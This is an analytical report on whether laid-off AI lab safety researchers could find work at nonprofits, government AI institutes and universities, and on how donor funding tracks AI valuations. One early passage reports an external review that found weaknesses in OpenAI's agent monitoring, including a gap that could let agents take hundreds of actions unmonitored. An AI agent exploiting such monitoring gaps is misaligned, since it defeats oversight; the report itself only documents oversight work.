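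Redwood Research's access came earlier, at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise that ran from July 21 to August 11, though METR and Redwood disclosed it only on October 22. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and kept the computers they used in the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not disclose on their own that it had done so.

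This work involves only twelve people so far, six from METR at Anthropic and six that Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI under the November agreements. A nonprofit that hired 20 former lab researchers to do it would have to persuade the labs to let more people in. Each visiting team also needs time from the lab's own staff, and a company that had just laid people off might have less staff time available.

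Ties to a former employer can also limit which companies a researcher can evaluate. Under Anthropic's conditions for independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Because of the lock-up and the rules on trading plans, someone who left Anthropic this winter might be unable to sell all her shares for months. She could assess OpenAI in the meantime, but AI companies worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, and OpenAI might be nervous about someone who had recently worked for its main competitor.

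Even when a company gives an outside group good access, most researchers still don't have it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after the October announcement, studies how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a university researcher who doubted the conclusions could not check them.

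The evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested and led it to leave out some unflattering claims that were weakly supported and not very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. This dependence means the companies partly control how many people can usefully do this work, however many the nonprofits can afford to hire.

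Computing power is easier to get, because money can buy it. Engineers interviewing at AI companies now ask how much of it they will have, according to TechSpot's *Tech hiring evolves as candidates ask for AI compute alongside pay*. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor, uses the example of a senior engineer who earns $375,000 a year and whose use of AI models costs another $100,000. If 150 new researchers each needed $100,000 of computing power a year, the total would be $15 million. METR avoids part of this cost because AI companies let it use their models for free, which it describes as significant. It refuses money from the companies and donations from their employees. If the companies ran short of cash and ended the free access, every researcher at METR would become more expensive.

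### New posts per year

Nobody publishes the number of vacancies across the field, but its size and growth rate give a rough idea of how many posts it creates:

new posts per year = people already employed × annual growth rate

If 300 researchers worked outside the labs, to use a round figure, and their number grew by 25 percent a year, there would be 75 new posts in the first year and about 94 (25 percent of 375) in the second. If labs laid off 150 safety researchers and all of them wanted such a post, they would fill every opening for about 22 months and leave none for newcomers.

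The figure of 300 is an illustration. The September 2025 headcount implies about 520 technical researchers outside the labs, about 340 of them at nonprofits and small companies. The table shows the first year's new posts for each figure, and how long it would take to place 150 people if as many posts opened every year.

| Researchers outside the labs | 10% growth | 25% growth | 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
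| 300 (illustration) | 30 posts, 5 years | 75 posts, 2 years | 120 posts, 1.3 years |
| 340 (nonprofits and small companies) | 34 posts, 4.4 years | 85 posts, 1.8 years | 136 posts, 1.1 years |
| 520 (all employers outside the labs) | 52 posts, 2.9 years | 130 posts, 1.2 years | 208 posts, 0.7 years |

The middle column's growth rate of 25 percent a year is close to the 26 percent implied by the headcount's figures for 2022 and 2025. That is probably optimistic for a slump, because part of the measured growth probably came from a wider search, and those were good years for raising money. But the headcount may be too low. If the true number outside the labs were twice as high, 25 percent growth would create 260 posts a year, enough to take on the 150 people within seven months.

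Staff turnover adds openings that the formula leaves out. If one in ten of the 520 left for a lab or another field each year, employers would have 52 positions to fill. But if labs stopped hiring, staff would lose their most attractive alternative, so fewer would leave just when more people needed those positions.

The assumption of 150 applicants matters as much as the growth rate. It is more than the 90 technical safety researchers the 2025 headcount found at the labs, and about 40 percent of the number implied by Olson's higher estimate. Many of those laid off would join technology companies or trading firms, or start their own companies. If only 45 people, half of the 90, looked for independent work, they would need about a third of one year's posts at 25 percent growth. Independent organizations could probably hire that many, though the newcomers might have to accept lower pay or move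 to another city.

### Would former lab staff ease the shortage or add to it?

The hopeful view is that cuts at AI companies would send nonprofits the people they can't find now. A researcher who led a team of five at Google DeepMind could lead one at a nonprofit, and each new team lead would let the nonprofit hire several more people. Barnes says METR could pay for a much larger team if the people existed.

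However, an organization can only grow so fast. Even experienced researchers need time to learn how a new employer works, and existing staff have to explain it. MATS's interviewees warned that growing too quickly could overwhelm those staff. If 20 researchers joined a nonprofit of 35 in one quarter, more than a third of the staff would be new, and most of the original 35 would spend part of their week helping them.

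Which view is right depends largely on how many of the arrivals could supervise others. Let f be the share who could, and m the number of people each can supervise. The arrivals who can't lead a team use up one place each. Per arrival, the number of places left over for juniors is then:

places left over = f × m − (1 − f)

If each supervisor can handle three people, the arrivals make room for juniors when more than a quarter of them can supervise. Suppose a third of the 150 can. Those 50 create 150 places, and the other 100 arrivals fill all but 50, which can go to juniors. If only a tenth can supervise, they create 45 places for 135 people, and existing staff have to supervise the other 90. The formula slightly overstates the need for supervisors, because some researchers can work alone.

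No figures exist on what share of lab safety researchers could lead a team. If share prices fell, recent joiners would have the strongest financial reason to leave, but they would probably be among the least likely to have led a team. In a general layoff, the share of departing researchers who could lead a team would depend on whom the companies let go.

Nonprofits also can't always use the experience people gain at a lab. MATS distinguishes between lab staff who research new safety methods and those who build the methods into products. The second job requires senior software engineers who can make a model safer without making it worse at everything else, and nobody can study that problem properly outside a lab. Until recently a nonprofit would have had little use for such an engineer. That may be changing, because evaluators now read the labs' internal code, and someone who used to build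 monitoring systems would know where to look for weaknesses.

People could also leave together and found a new organization. A group of six who already know one another has its own leader and projects and needs no outside supervision. It needs someone to run its operations, though, and the April review suggests that experienced heads of operations are scarce, while finance and legal staff could be hired from outside the field. The group also needs a donor willing to fund a team with no record as an independent organization.

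After a large wave of layoffs, the pessimistic view would probably be closer to the truth in the first year, because organizations would run out of time to train people before they ran out of good applicants. Over two or three years, the new supervisors could make a real difference if the money lasted. In the example with 50 places left over for juniors, the field would need to pay for 200 new posts, compared with the 130 it would create in a year at its recent growth rate. The 150 former lab researchers alone would cost about $75 million a year at METR's top salary, or $30 million at $200,000 each, before overhead.

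A slow increase in departures would be easier for nonprofits to handle. If 30 people moved each year because their equity had lost value, the same 150 people would arrive over five years instead of one. Nonprofits could choose those who would relieve the shortage of supervisors and give them time to settle in before hiring juniors to work under them.

### What would happen to junior applicants

Junior researchers already face a crowded job market. The April review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Even if the higher headcount of 520 is correct and grows by 25 percent a year, there would be only 130 new technical posts a year outside the labs.

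The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some people complete more than one fellowship, others go back to finish a degree, and some join a lab. Still, the numbers are hard to reconcile with past success rates. According to the review, MATS reports that 80 percent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If 80 percent of this year's 2,000 fellows did the same, those 1,600 people would outnumber the entire field in the September 2025 headcount, including policy staff. Either the headcount leaves out many jobs, or most of this year's fellows will not find one in AI safety soon.

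In a hiring contraction, the labs would stop taking new graduates, who would also have to compete with experienced people from the labs for the remaining posts. An employer with too few supervisors will nearly always prefer a candidate who needs less supervision, and a fall in lab pay would make that candidate affordable. A fellow who would have been the third choice for a job in 2026 might be the tenth in a slump.

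Some juniors would be hard to replace even then, such as a doctoral student who has spent four years on a method that nobody at the labs uses. Policy applicants might also be less affected, since technical researchers from labs rarely have the government experience that policy employers want. Juniors who mainly run experiments on other people's ideas would be in the weakest position. MATS's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years anyway.

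Former lab researchers could help some of these people without taking a permanent job at a nonprofit. Fellowships need mentors, and a researcher with savings might be willing to supervise three fellows for a few months while deciding what to do next. The fellows would work closely with a respected researcher, which is the experience employers value most, but they would still need a job afterwards.

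If juniors can't get hired for two years, most of the harm to the field will come later. Today's supervisors started as juniors whom someone had time to train. An organization that fills every opening with former lab staff will have a stronger team next year, but if those people return to the labs when hiring resumes, it will lose its senior researchers and have trained nobody to replace them.

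## Public budgets and hiring rules: what government institutes and universities could take on

Nonprofits would probably reach their hiring limits in the first year after a general layoff, so many researchers would also apply to government institutes and universities. In the September 2025 headcount, these employers had about 180 technical safety researchers, a little over a third of all those outside the labs. Taxes and tuition fees pay for much of their work, so a fall in AI shares would hurt them less directly than it would hurt a nonprofit with a few rich donors. But they have less freedom than a nonprofit to decide whom they hire, what they pay and when new hires can start.

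### The three main government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models that companies agree to share. The EU AI Office also enforces the EU AI Act. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand access to frontier models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their global turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

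The American body, part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 200, including over 100 technical | Not published | Over 140, including about 40 in the AI safety unit |
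| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan | Not published separately |
| Top pay for researchers | About £145,000 in 2025 advertisements | About $195,000 on the normal scale, with exceptions | Set by the EU pay scale |
| Technical vacancies | None in late November 2026 | None at the end of September 2026 | About 40 posts of all kinds expected in 2027 |
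| Citizenship | Almost any for technical jobs | US only | Normally an EU country |
| Security vetting | Depends on the job | Not published | Not published |
| Time to hire | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The UK budget figure is an inference from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts the American center's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's funding. Staff counts for the EU's safety unit vary slightly, possibly because they come from different months. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 in July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gives 37.

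Citizenship rules could matter more than pay, because the labs recruit worldwide. A Canadian or Indian researcher laid off in San Francisco could not work for the American center, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The British institute could sponsor that researcher's visa for a technical job. For policy and operations jobs, it must follow the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people already settled in the UK, so an American policy researcher would usually not qualify.

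Security vetting narrows the choice further. According to the UK institute's careers page, the two lower levels of security check usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs a check, but a newcomer from California might be unable to work on some of the most sensitive tests until 2028 or 2029, even if they had run similar tests at a lab.

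### How the UK institute came to hire from the labs

The British government set up the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023 with £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. The main difficulty was that ordinary civil service salaries were far too low for the people he wanted, and his direct access to the prime minister helped to get around this.

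The solution was to pay technical staff a base salary in line with civil service grades, plus a "technical talent allowance". In advertisements from 2024 and 2025, the top package was £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance. According to the advertisements, these jobs fell outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists because they required deep knowledge of frontier AI. More recent packages may be higher.

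The allowance is ordinary income, but the institute's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary. On the top package, the contribution is about £20,000 a year, or 14 percent of total pay, which is still generous by the standards of private employers.

The British institute pays its best researchers £145,000, or a little under $200,000. That is about as much as the American center can offer on its normal scale, but less than half of METR's top salary. The British offer is more competitive in London, where salaries are lower than in San Francisco. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters there, so someone leaving DeepMind could join the institute without moving.

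The approach worked quickly. In less than three months, the institute hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier labs, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Ten people with five years each would reach that total, but even ten such people would have been a large group for any government at the time.

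In June 2026, the AI Security Institute listed Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who both came from labs, among its leaders. Both have since changed roles. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and the careers page now describes Irving as the former chief scientist. The institute's advertisement for a new director says they will run its roughly 200 staff jointly with a chief research officer. People also leave the institute for labs, including Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who went to OpenAI.

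Researchers may care less about the institute's salary than about the access the job provides. The institute offers use of several frontier models before their release, ample computing power and the freedom to publish, which few nonprofits can match. Working there would therefore replace part of the research access that someone would lose by leaving a lab.

### Room for more people in London

On October 24 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed this in his budget the following week (Professional Security, *Budget comments*). Neither article gives the number of years the money has to last.

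The number of people the institute could hire with the £120 million depends on how many years it spreads the spending over. A budget of about $80 million for 200 staff works out at roughly $400,000 (£300,000) per person, which covers computing power and grants to outside researchers as well as salaries. At that rate, the institute could add about 130 people, perhaps half of them technical, if it spent the money over three years, but only 80 over five. It might also spend most of the money on computing power and hire hardly anyone.

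A month after the announcement, the AI Security Institute's careers page listed no open technical roles. The only engineering vacancy was for someone to work on the institute's own office technology. The lack of technical vacancies may be temporary, because the institute had advertised for a security research engineer in July (AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*) and a technical programme manager in August. It may also be unable to spend the new money until the British financial year starts in April.

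For someone who has just lost a job, the timing of a vacancy matters as much as the size of next year's budget. Technical applicants go through one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, which could be fairly quick, but only when a vacancy is open.

### Budgets and dismissals at NIST

The American center is much smaller. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money. Only $10 million of the $55 million was for the center. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's total funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years.

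IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each of the center's technical staff, which is the top of the highest grade (GS-15) on the normal federal pay scale. Benefits and running costs bring this to about $350,000 a year, and IFP adds roughly 30 percent for further overhead, contractors and computing power. On these assumptions, each post costs about $454,000, and $15 million pays for about 33 people. Team leaders would need more than the GS-15 limit. NIST can pay more through special categories for senior scientists, but IFP does not estimate how many people NIST could hire this way.

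*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, though IFP gives the new figure as $27 million. The extra $17 million would pay for about 37 more people. In June the House and Senate were still working on their own versions of the budget. That month a House committee also approved a bill to write the center into law, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026). The law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the center.

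IFP thinks the center would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it, which would pay for about 185 people on the same assumptions. IFP wants the center to grow and chose the assumptions itself, but a staff of 185 would be close to the size of the British institute.

Researchers thinking of joining NIST have reason to worry about how long the job would last. By May 2025 it had lost about 420 employees, according to a NIST budget presentation, or roughly an eighth of its workforce. Most of the methods were voluntary, such as early retirement and an offer of several months' pay for resigning. But NIST also dismissed probationary staff, who are in their first year or two in a federal job and are much easier to dismiss than their colleagues. Anyone hired from an AI lab would be on probation at first.

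The administration also tried to cut NIST's budget for fiscal year 2026 by about $628 million, to $831.9 million, according to NIST (2025). Congress refused, but funding for NIST's own laboratories still fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million. NIST's total budget appeared to rise sharply because it included $663 million for local projects chosen by members of Congress. The 2027 request would cut laboratory funding to $729 million while more than doubling the AI center's share.

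The center also has no permanent head. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to AP, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of its senior officials will leave to work for the White House. Some people think their move could bring the center more money and influence. But a safety researcher who leaves a lab to publish freely would be taking a big risk by going there now.

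In September none of the center's six teams was hiring. One of them, which studies how people use AI, takes part in a research fellowship run by the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

### Slow growth in Brussels

The EU AI Office has the firmest plan to hire. Its regulation and safety units together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The posts will probably go to lawyers, policy specialists and technical staff. A European Commission (2026) recruitment call that closed on September 8 offered an initial one-year contract in Brussels, extendable to a total of six years.

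That is a weak offer to someone with several other options. Staff rules normally require EU citizenship, and salaries follow a fixed scale, which Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives as a main reason for slow recruitment. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, a career EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

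The office has also lost at least two staff to the British institute in London, both in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Two is a small number, but the moves fit with the idea that a public employer can compete for these people if it has flexible pay and good access to models.

Eight think tanks want the office to grow much faster and have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Even in a severe slump at the labs, researchers could not move into those posts unless the Commission created them.

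If the British institute spread its new money over three years, Congress approved the full American request and the EU filled all its planned posts, the three bodies would add about 200 people, perhaps a little over 100 of them technical. That is close to the number that all employers outside the labs add in a year at their recent rate. But the hiring would take until about 2029, and citizenship rules would bar any given applicant from many of the jobs.

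### When Washington tried to hire laid-off technology workers

The US government has tried before to hire workers laid off by technology companies. In late 2022 and early 2023, Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others laid off tens of thousands of people. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs one of the largest computer systems in government, had about 1,000 technology vacancies and openly recruited them. Across all agencies, the government reportedly aimed to hire about 22,000 technology workers in fiscal year 2023. Nonprofits organized online job fairs to introduce applicants to public employers.

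There seems to be no official count of how many laid-off workers took these jobs, so how much they helped meet the targets is unknown. The obstacles are better documented. The federal government took about 100 days on average to hire someone, against its own goal of 80, and a person with a mortgage might accept a private offer in that time.

The delay made no difference to many immigrants, because most federal jobs are open only to US citizens. Workers on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for foreign engineers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or leave the country. They could not have waited 100 days even if they had been eligible. The same limits would apply to foreign researchers laid off by Anthropic or OpenAI, and would push them towards whichever employer could make an offer first.

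Pay was the other big problem. The Department of Veterans Affairs got permission for a special pay scale that raised its technology staff's salaries by about 17 percent on average, but the raise took effect in July 2023, about half a year after the worst of the layoffs. A government that wanted to recruit from shrinking labs would need to have its pay exemptions in place beforehand, as Britain does.

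In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, and by the following July they had hired just over 200. The hires worked across the government, many in data or management jobs that have little to do with safety research. Still, the campaign shows that agencies can hire about 200 specialists in nine months when the president makes it a priority.

Many of the gains did not last. In early 2025 the new administration dismissed large numbers of probationary staff, including people hired during the campaign, and in March it closed 18F, an in-house team of technology experts. Future applicants will remember this, and a researcher who has just been laid off may be especially reluctant to take a job that a change of government could end.

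### How universities hire

A researcher from a lab could join a university in two main ways, and they differ greatly in speed and security.

New professors usually start on the tenure track, a trial period of about six years that can lead to a permanent post. Most American departments advertise these jobs in the autumn, interview between January and March, and have new hires start in August or September. Someone laid off in October can apply at once and start about ten months later, but someone laid off in February has missed that year's round and may wait 18 months. British universities advertise throughout the year.

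Universities also have few tenure-track jobs. North American universities award about 2,000 doctorates in computing a year, and only a small minority of the graduates go straight into tenure-track posts. A department may hire two or three people in a good year across all of computer science, so a safety researcher must compete with specialists in fields such as databases and robotics. Strong research done inside a company will count for little if the company did not allow it to be published.

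The other route is a research post funded by a professor's grant. A postdoctoral researcher or research scientist can start within weeks, without a vote of the whole department. The job lasts as long as the grant, often two or three years.

Such posts cost a grant more than the salary. Suppose benefits add 30 percent to the salary, and the university charges another 55 percent of that total for buildings and administration. A postdoctoral researcher on $75,000 then costs the grant about $151,000 a year, and a senior researcher on $200,000 costs about $403,000. A grant of $1 million over three years provides about $333,000 a year, which could pay for two postdoctoral researchers but not the senior researcher, even if the professor spent nothing on students or equipment.

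Universities can therefore take on junior people much more easily than the experienced researchers nonprofits most want. This could help fellows and new graduates who would lose out to former lab staff for jobs elsewhere. But having more junior people would make supervision harder to find, since professors are in short supply too.

### Public grants and computing power

Funding for research posts in the United States has become less certain. In spring 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of computer science at American universities, canceled more than 1,500 grants. Most were about diversity or misinformation, so the direct damage to AI safety was probably small. The administration then asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half for fiscal year 2026. Congress instead gave it about $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than the year before.

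The 2027 request again proposes cuts at the NSF, NIST and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress may well refuse again. But a professor who doesn't know whether next year's grants will exist is likely to put off hiring, so even cuts that Congress rejects can reduce the number of jobs.

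Computing power is a further limit. The NSF's standard award for new professors starts at $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. That has to pay for a student and everything else, yet in the earlier example, one senior engineer might spend $100,000 a year on AI models alone. Public computing centers help. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has more than 5,000 advanced AI chips, and the NSF runs a pilot program that gives American researchers computing time, partly donated by companies. But researchers usually have to apply for a fixed allocation, which would be an adjustment for someone used to starting a large experiment the same afternoon.

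None of this gives researchers access to unreleased models. University researchers can still do a lot with models that anyone can download, including studying how a model's internals produce its answers, and they can publish all of it.

### Whether universities should try to match the labs

AI companies have been hiring people away from universities for years. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), an essay in *Nature*, cites a model based on almost seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. This compares two extremes and does not give the total number of people who left, but it suggests that universities lose the people who would by now be running their own groups.

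Sanders and Schneier think universities should attract people with intellectual freedom and work in the public interest rather than try to compete on pay. They cite studies in which companies that let researchers publish could pay about 20 percent less than those that did not, a result similar to Stern's. They would also raise pay for students and postdoctoral researchers and hold back the salaries of star professors.

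The argument makes sense for science as a whole but fits a slump at the labs less well. Better pay for junior researchers would help universities hire new graduates, but holding back senior salaries would make it harder to hire an experienced team leader from a lab, who could supervise several of those graduates. A discount of 20 percent is much smaller than the gap between a professor's salary and a lab's total pay. The people universities could attract on these terms are mostly those who are already rich, have lost their jobs, or never cared much about money.

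A university could also give a former lab researcher with savings an unpaid visiting position until the next round of faculty hiring.

### The closure of Microsoft's Silicon Valley lab

On September 18, 2014, Microsoft closed its research lab in Mountain View, California, as part of a company-wide plan to cut 18,000 jobs. Reports at the time said the lab lost about 50 jobs. The lab was respected for its work on privacy, algorithms and large computer systems, and several of its members could have been professors at leading universities. A few people, including the Turing Award winner Leslie Lamport, stayed with Microsoft.

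Microsoft closed the lab at an awkward time for researchers who wanted academic jobs. They had a couple of months to prepare applications, and any post they won would not start until the autumn of 2015, so they needed income in the meantime. Academic computer scientists wrote an open letter to Microsoft protesting the way it had closed the lab.

Most of the researchers whose later careers are easy to trace went to other companies. Michael Isard, Ilya Mironov and Kunal Talwar joined Google, and Andrew Goldberg joined Amazon. Dahlia Malkhi, Marcos Aguilera and several colleagues from the old lab started a research group at VMware, a software company.

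Some reached universities after a delay. Alexandr Andoni spent time at a research institute in Berkeley and became a professor at Columbia in 2015. Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum both worked at Samsung before Reingold went to Stanford and Rothblum to the Weizmann Institute in Israel. A count at the end of 2014 would have shown hardly any of them in faculty jobs.

The Mountain View researchers had published extensively in fields that universities already taught, yet only a minority went into academia. Technology companies were growing fast in 2014 and were glad to hire them. If the AI labs all cut back at once, a larger share of safety researchers would probably seek university jobs. But there would be no more faculty posts than in a normal year, and many safety researchers have published less than the Mountain View group had.

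The case also suggests temporary jobs matter a great deal. Samsung and the institute in Berkeley gave people somewhere to work until a university could take them. In a slump, a nonprofit or government fellowship could do the same for safety researchers, if someone had arranged the money in advance.

### Public money in a recession

Government institutes are the least exposed to a recession itself. Tax revenue falls when the economy shrinks, but a national government can borrow, and these institutes are tiny. IFP calculates that even if the United States spent as large a share of its budget on AI testing as Britain does, the cost would be $850 million a year, a very small fraction of federal spending. A government doesn't need to cut an institute of this size to balance its budget, and one worried about AI could easily double it during a slump.

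Governments don't always make that choice, and they can change their minds. In February 2009, during a severe recession, Congress gave the NSF an extra $3 billion, almost half its normal annual budget. In May 2010, as Britain was recovering from the same crisis, its new government froze most civil service recruitment to reduce the deficit. The British example suggests that public jobs may be easiest to get early in a downturn and harder two years later, when politicians focus on reducing debt. Lab staff who waited a year or two for their shares to recover could miss the best time to apply.

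NIST lost 420 employees while the economy was growing. A change of president or secretary of commerce is a bigger danger to NIST's AI center than a fall in tax revenue.

Universities are more exposed, because they have several sources of money that can fall together. Most American states must balance their budgets each year, and their funding per student at public universities fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2012. Private universities rely on endowments, large pools of invested donations, which lost almost a fifth of their value on average in the year to June 2009. Many universities froze hiring. Tuition fees made up part of the loss, since more people study when jobs are scarce, but more students do not immediately lead to more research posts.

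Public research grants can instead create jobs when other employers stop hiring. In 2009 the NSF paid for the Computing Innovation Fellows program, which gave temporary research jobs to new doctoral graduates in computing who could not find work because of hiring freezes. It supported 60 people in its first year and more than 120 over three years. When the pandemic led to another freeze in 2020, the NSF paid for a new round. A program of that size for AI safety could employ most of the new graduates whom the labs would otherwise have hired. The precedent is encouraging, but it depended on the NSF having money to spare and Congress being in favor of spending it.

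If AI companies shrank while the rest of the economy did well, most governments would still have the money to hire. California would be an exception because it taxes investment gains heavily. When technology shares crashed after 2000, its revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by about two thirds in two years. The University of California's Berkeley campus has one of the largest academic safety groups, and more former lab researchers would live near that group than near any other. But the university gets part of its money from the state, so it might be under a hiring freeze.

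## Financial records: how far funding would fall with AI valuations

Public employers could hire some of the people who left the labs, but most safety nonprofits depend on donations. Many of their largest donors made their money in technology, and several own shares in the AI companies that researchers would be leaving. A slump in AI valuations could therefore shrink nonprofits' budgets just as more people applied to work at them.

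The drop in funding would depend on what each donor owns and how much they have already given. If a donor gives a charity $10 million of Anthropic shares, she can't take them back, but the gift could still lose value until the charity sells them. Shares that are only pledged could also lose value, and the donor might withdraw the pledge. Cash already in a nonprofit's bank account isn't exposed to either risk.

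### The largest donor

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gives mainly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He wrote that many organizations got about 80 percent of their budget from it. If Good Ventures cut its grants by 30 percent, such an organization would lose about 24 percent of its budget.

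Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of that share. It probably rose for a while as Coefficient's grants for technical safety research grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Other donors have since given more. METR secured $71 million over six months of 2026, about half of Coefficient's technical safety grants for all of 2025. If most of METR's money came from other donors, Good Ventures' share may now be falling, though half is still a fair guess.

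Moskovitz was worth roughly $10 billion in March 2026, judging by a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* His fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, and from Asana, a software company he later started. Meta's shares count as AI-linked wealth because it trains frontier models. But Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it would probably lose less of its value than Anthropic if investors lost faith in AI.

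The couple also invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They cannot take the gift back, but its value still depends on Anthropic unless the nonprofit has sold the shares. No public accounts show how their whole fortune is divided between AI companies, other shares and cash.

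There is one good example of how a fall in this fortune affects grants. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help poor people. Technology shares then fell sharply, and Meta lost 64 percent of its value over the year. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about 40 percent, so it cut the planned amount by 30 percent, to $350 million. That was still more than it had given GiveWell's charities the year before, so they lost expected growth rather than existing funding.

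Organizations can also lose a dominant donor's support while share prices are rising. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks and of groups connected with the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of those decisions may have been right, but an organization that gets 80 percent of its budget from one donor has little protection if that donor withdraws.

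### Tallinn and the cryptocurrency donors

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he promised to give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million, and he gave about $51 million.

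Under a formula like that, a crash lowers the minimum that nonprofits receive. If ether's lowest price halves, so does the minimum. Tallinn's Anthropic shares have gained so much value since then that they may now matter more than his cryptocurrency, but the split between the two isn't public. A crash could reduce any funding he hasn't already paid out.

Two other people with cryptocurrency fortunes have already made large irrevocable gifts. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, donated $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds research. Jed McCaleb put about $1 billion into the Navigation Fund, whose grants, spread across several causes, rose from $4 million in its first year to over $60 million by 2025. These donors make the field only somewhat less dependent on AI shares, because cryptocurrencies can crash along with technology shares, as they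 did in 2022.

### Anthropic's founders, staff and company fund

Anthropic's listing could produce far more money than all of these donors combined. The company's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients.

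We can calculate the value of the pledges from the prospectus. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options, for a total of about 1.7 billion. The pledged 80 percent is 1.36 billion shares, worth $113 billion at the listing price of $83. If the share price fell 70 percent and the founders kept their pledges, they would still give away $34 billion.

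About half of employees take part in a separate donation program. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by earlier hires, and one for each pledged by later hires. Earlier hires could reportedly pledge up to half of their equity, while people who joined from 2025 could pledge up to a quarter.

Suppose an employee who joined in 2022 has 100,000 shares and pledges half of them. Anthropic adds 150,000, so charities get 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million at the listing price. A colleague who joined in 2025 has the same number of shares and pledges 25,000. Anthropic adds another 25,000, so charities get shares worth $4.15 million. If the share price fell 70 percent, the gifts would be worth about $5 million and $1.2 million.

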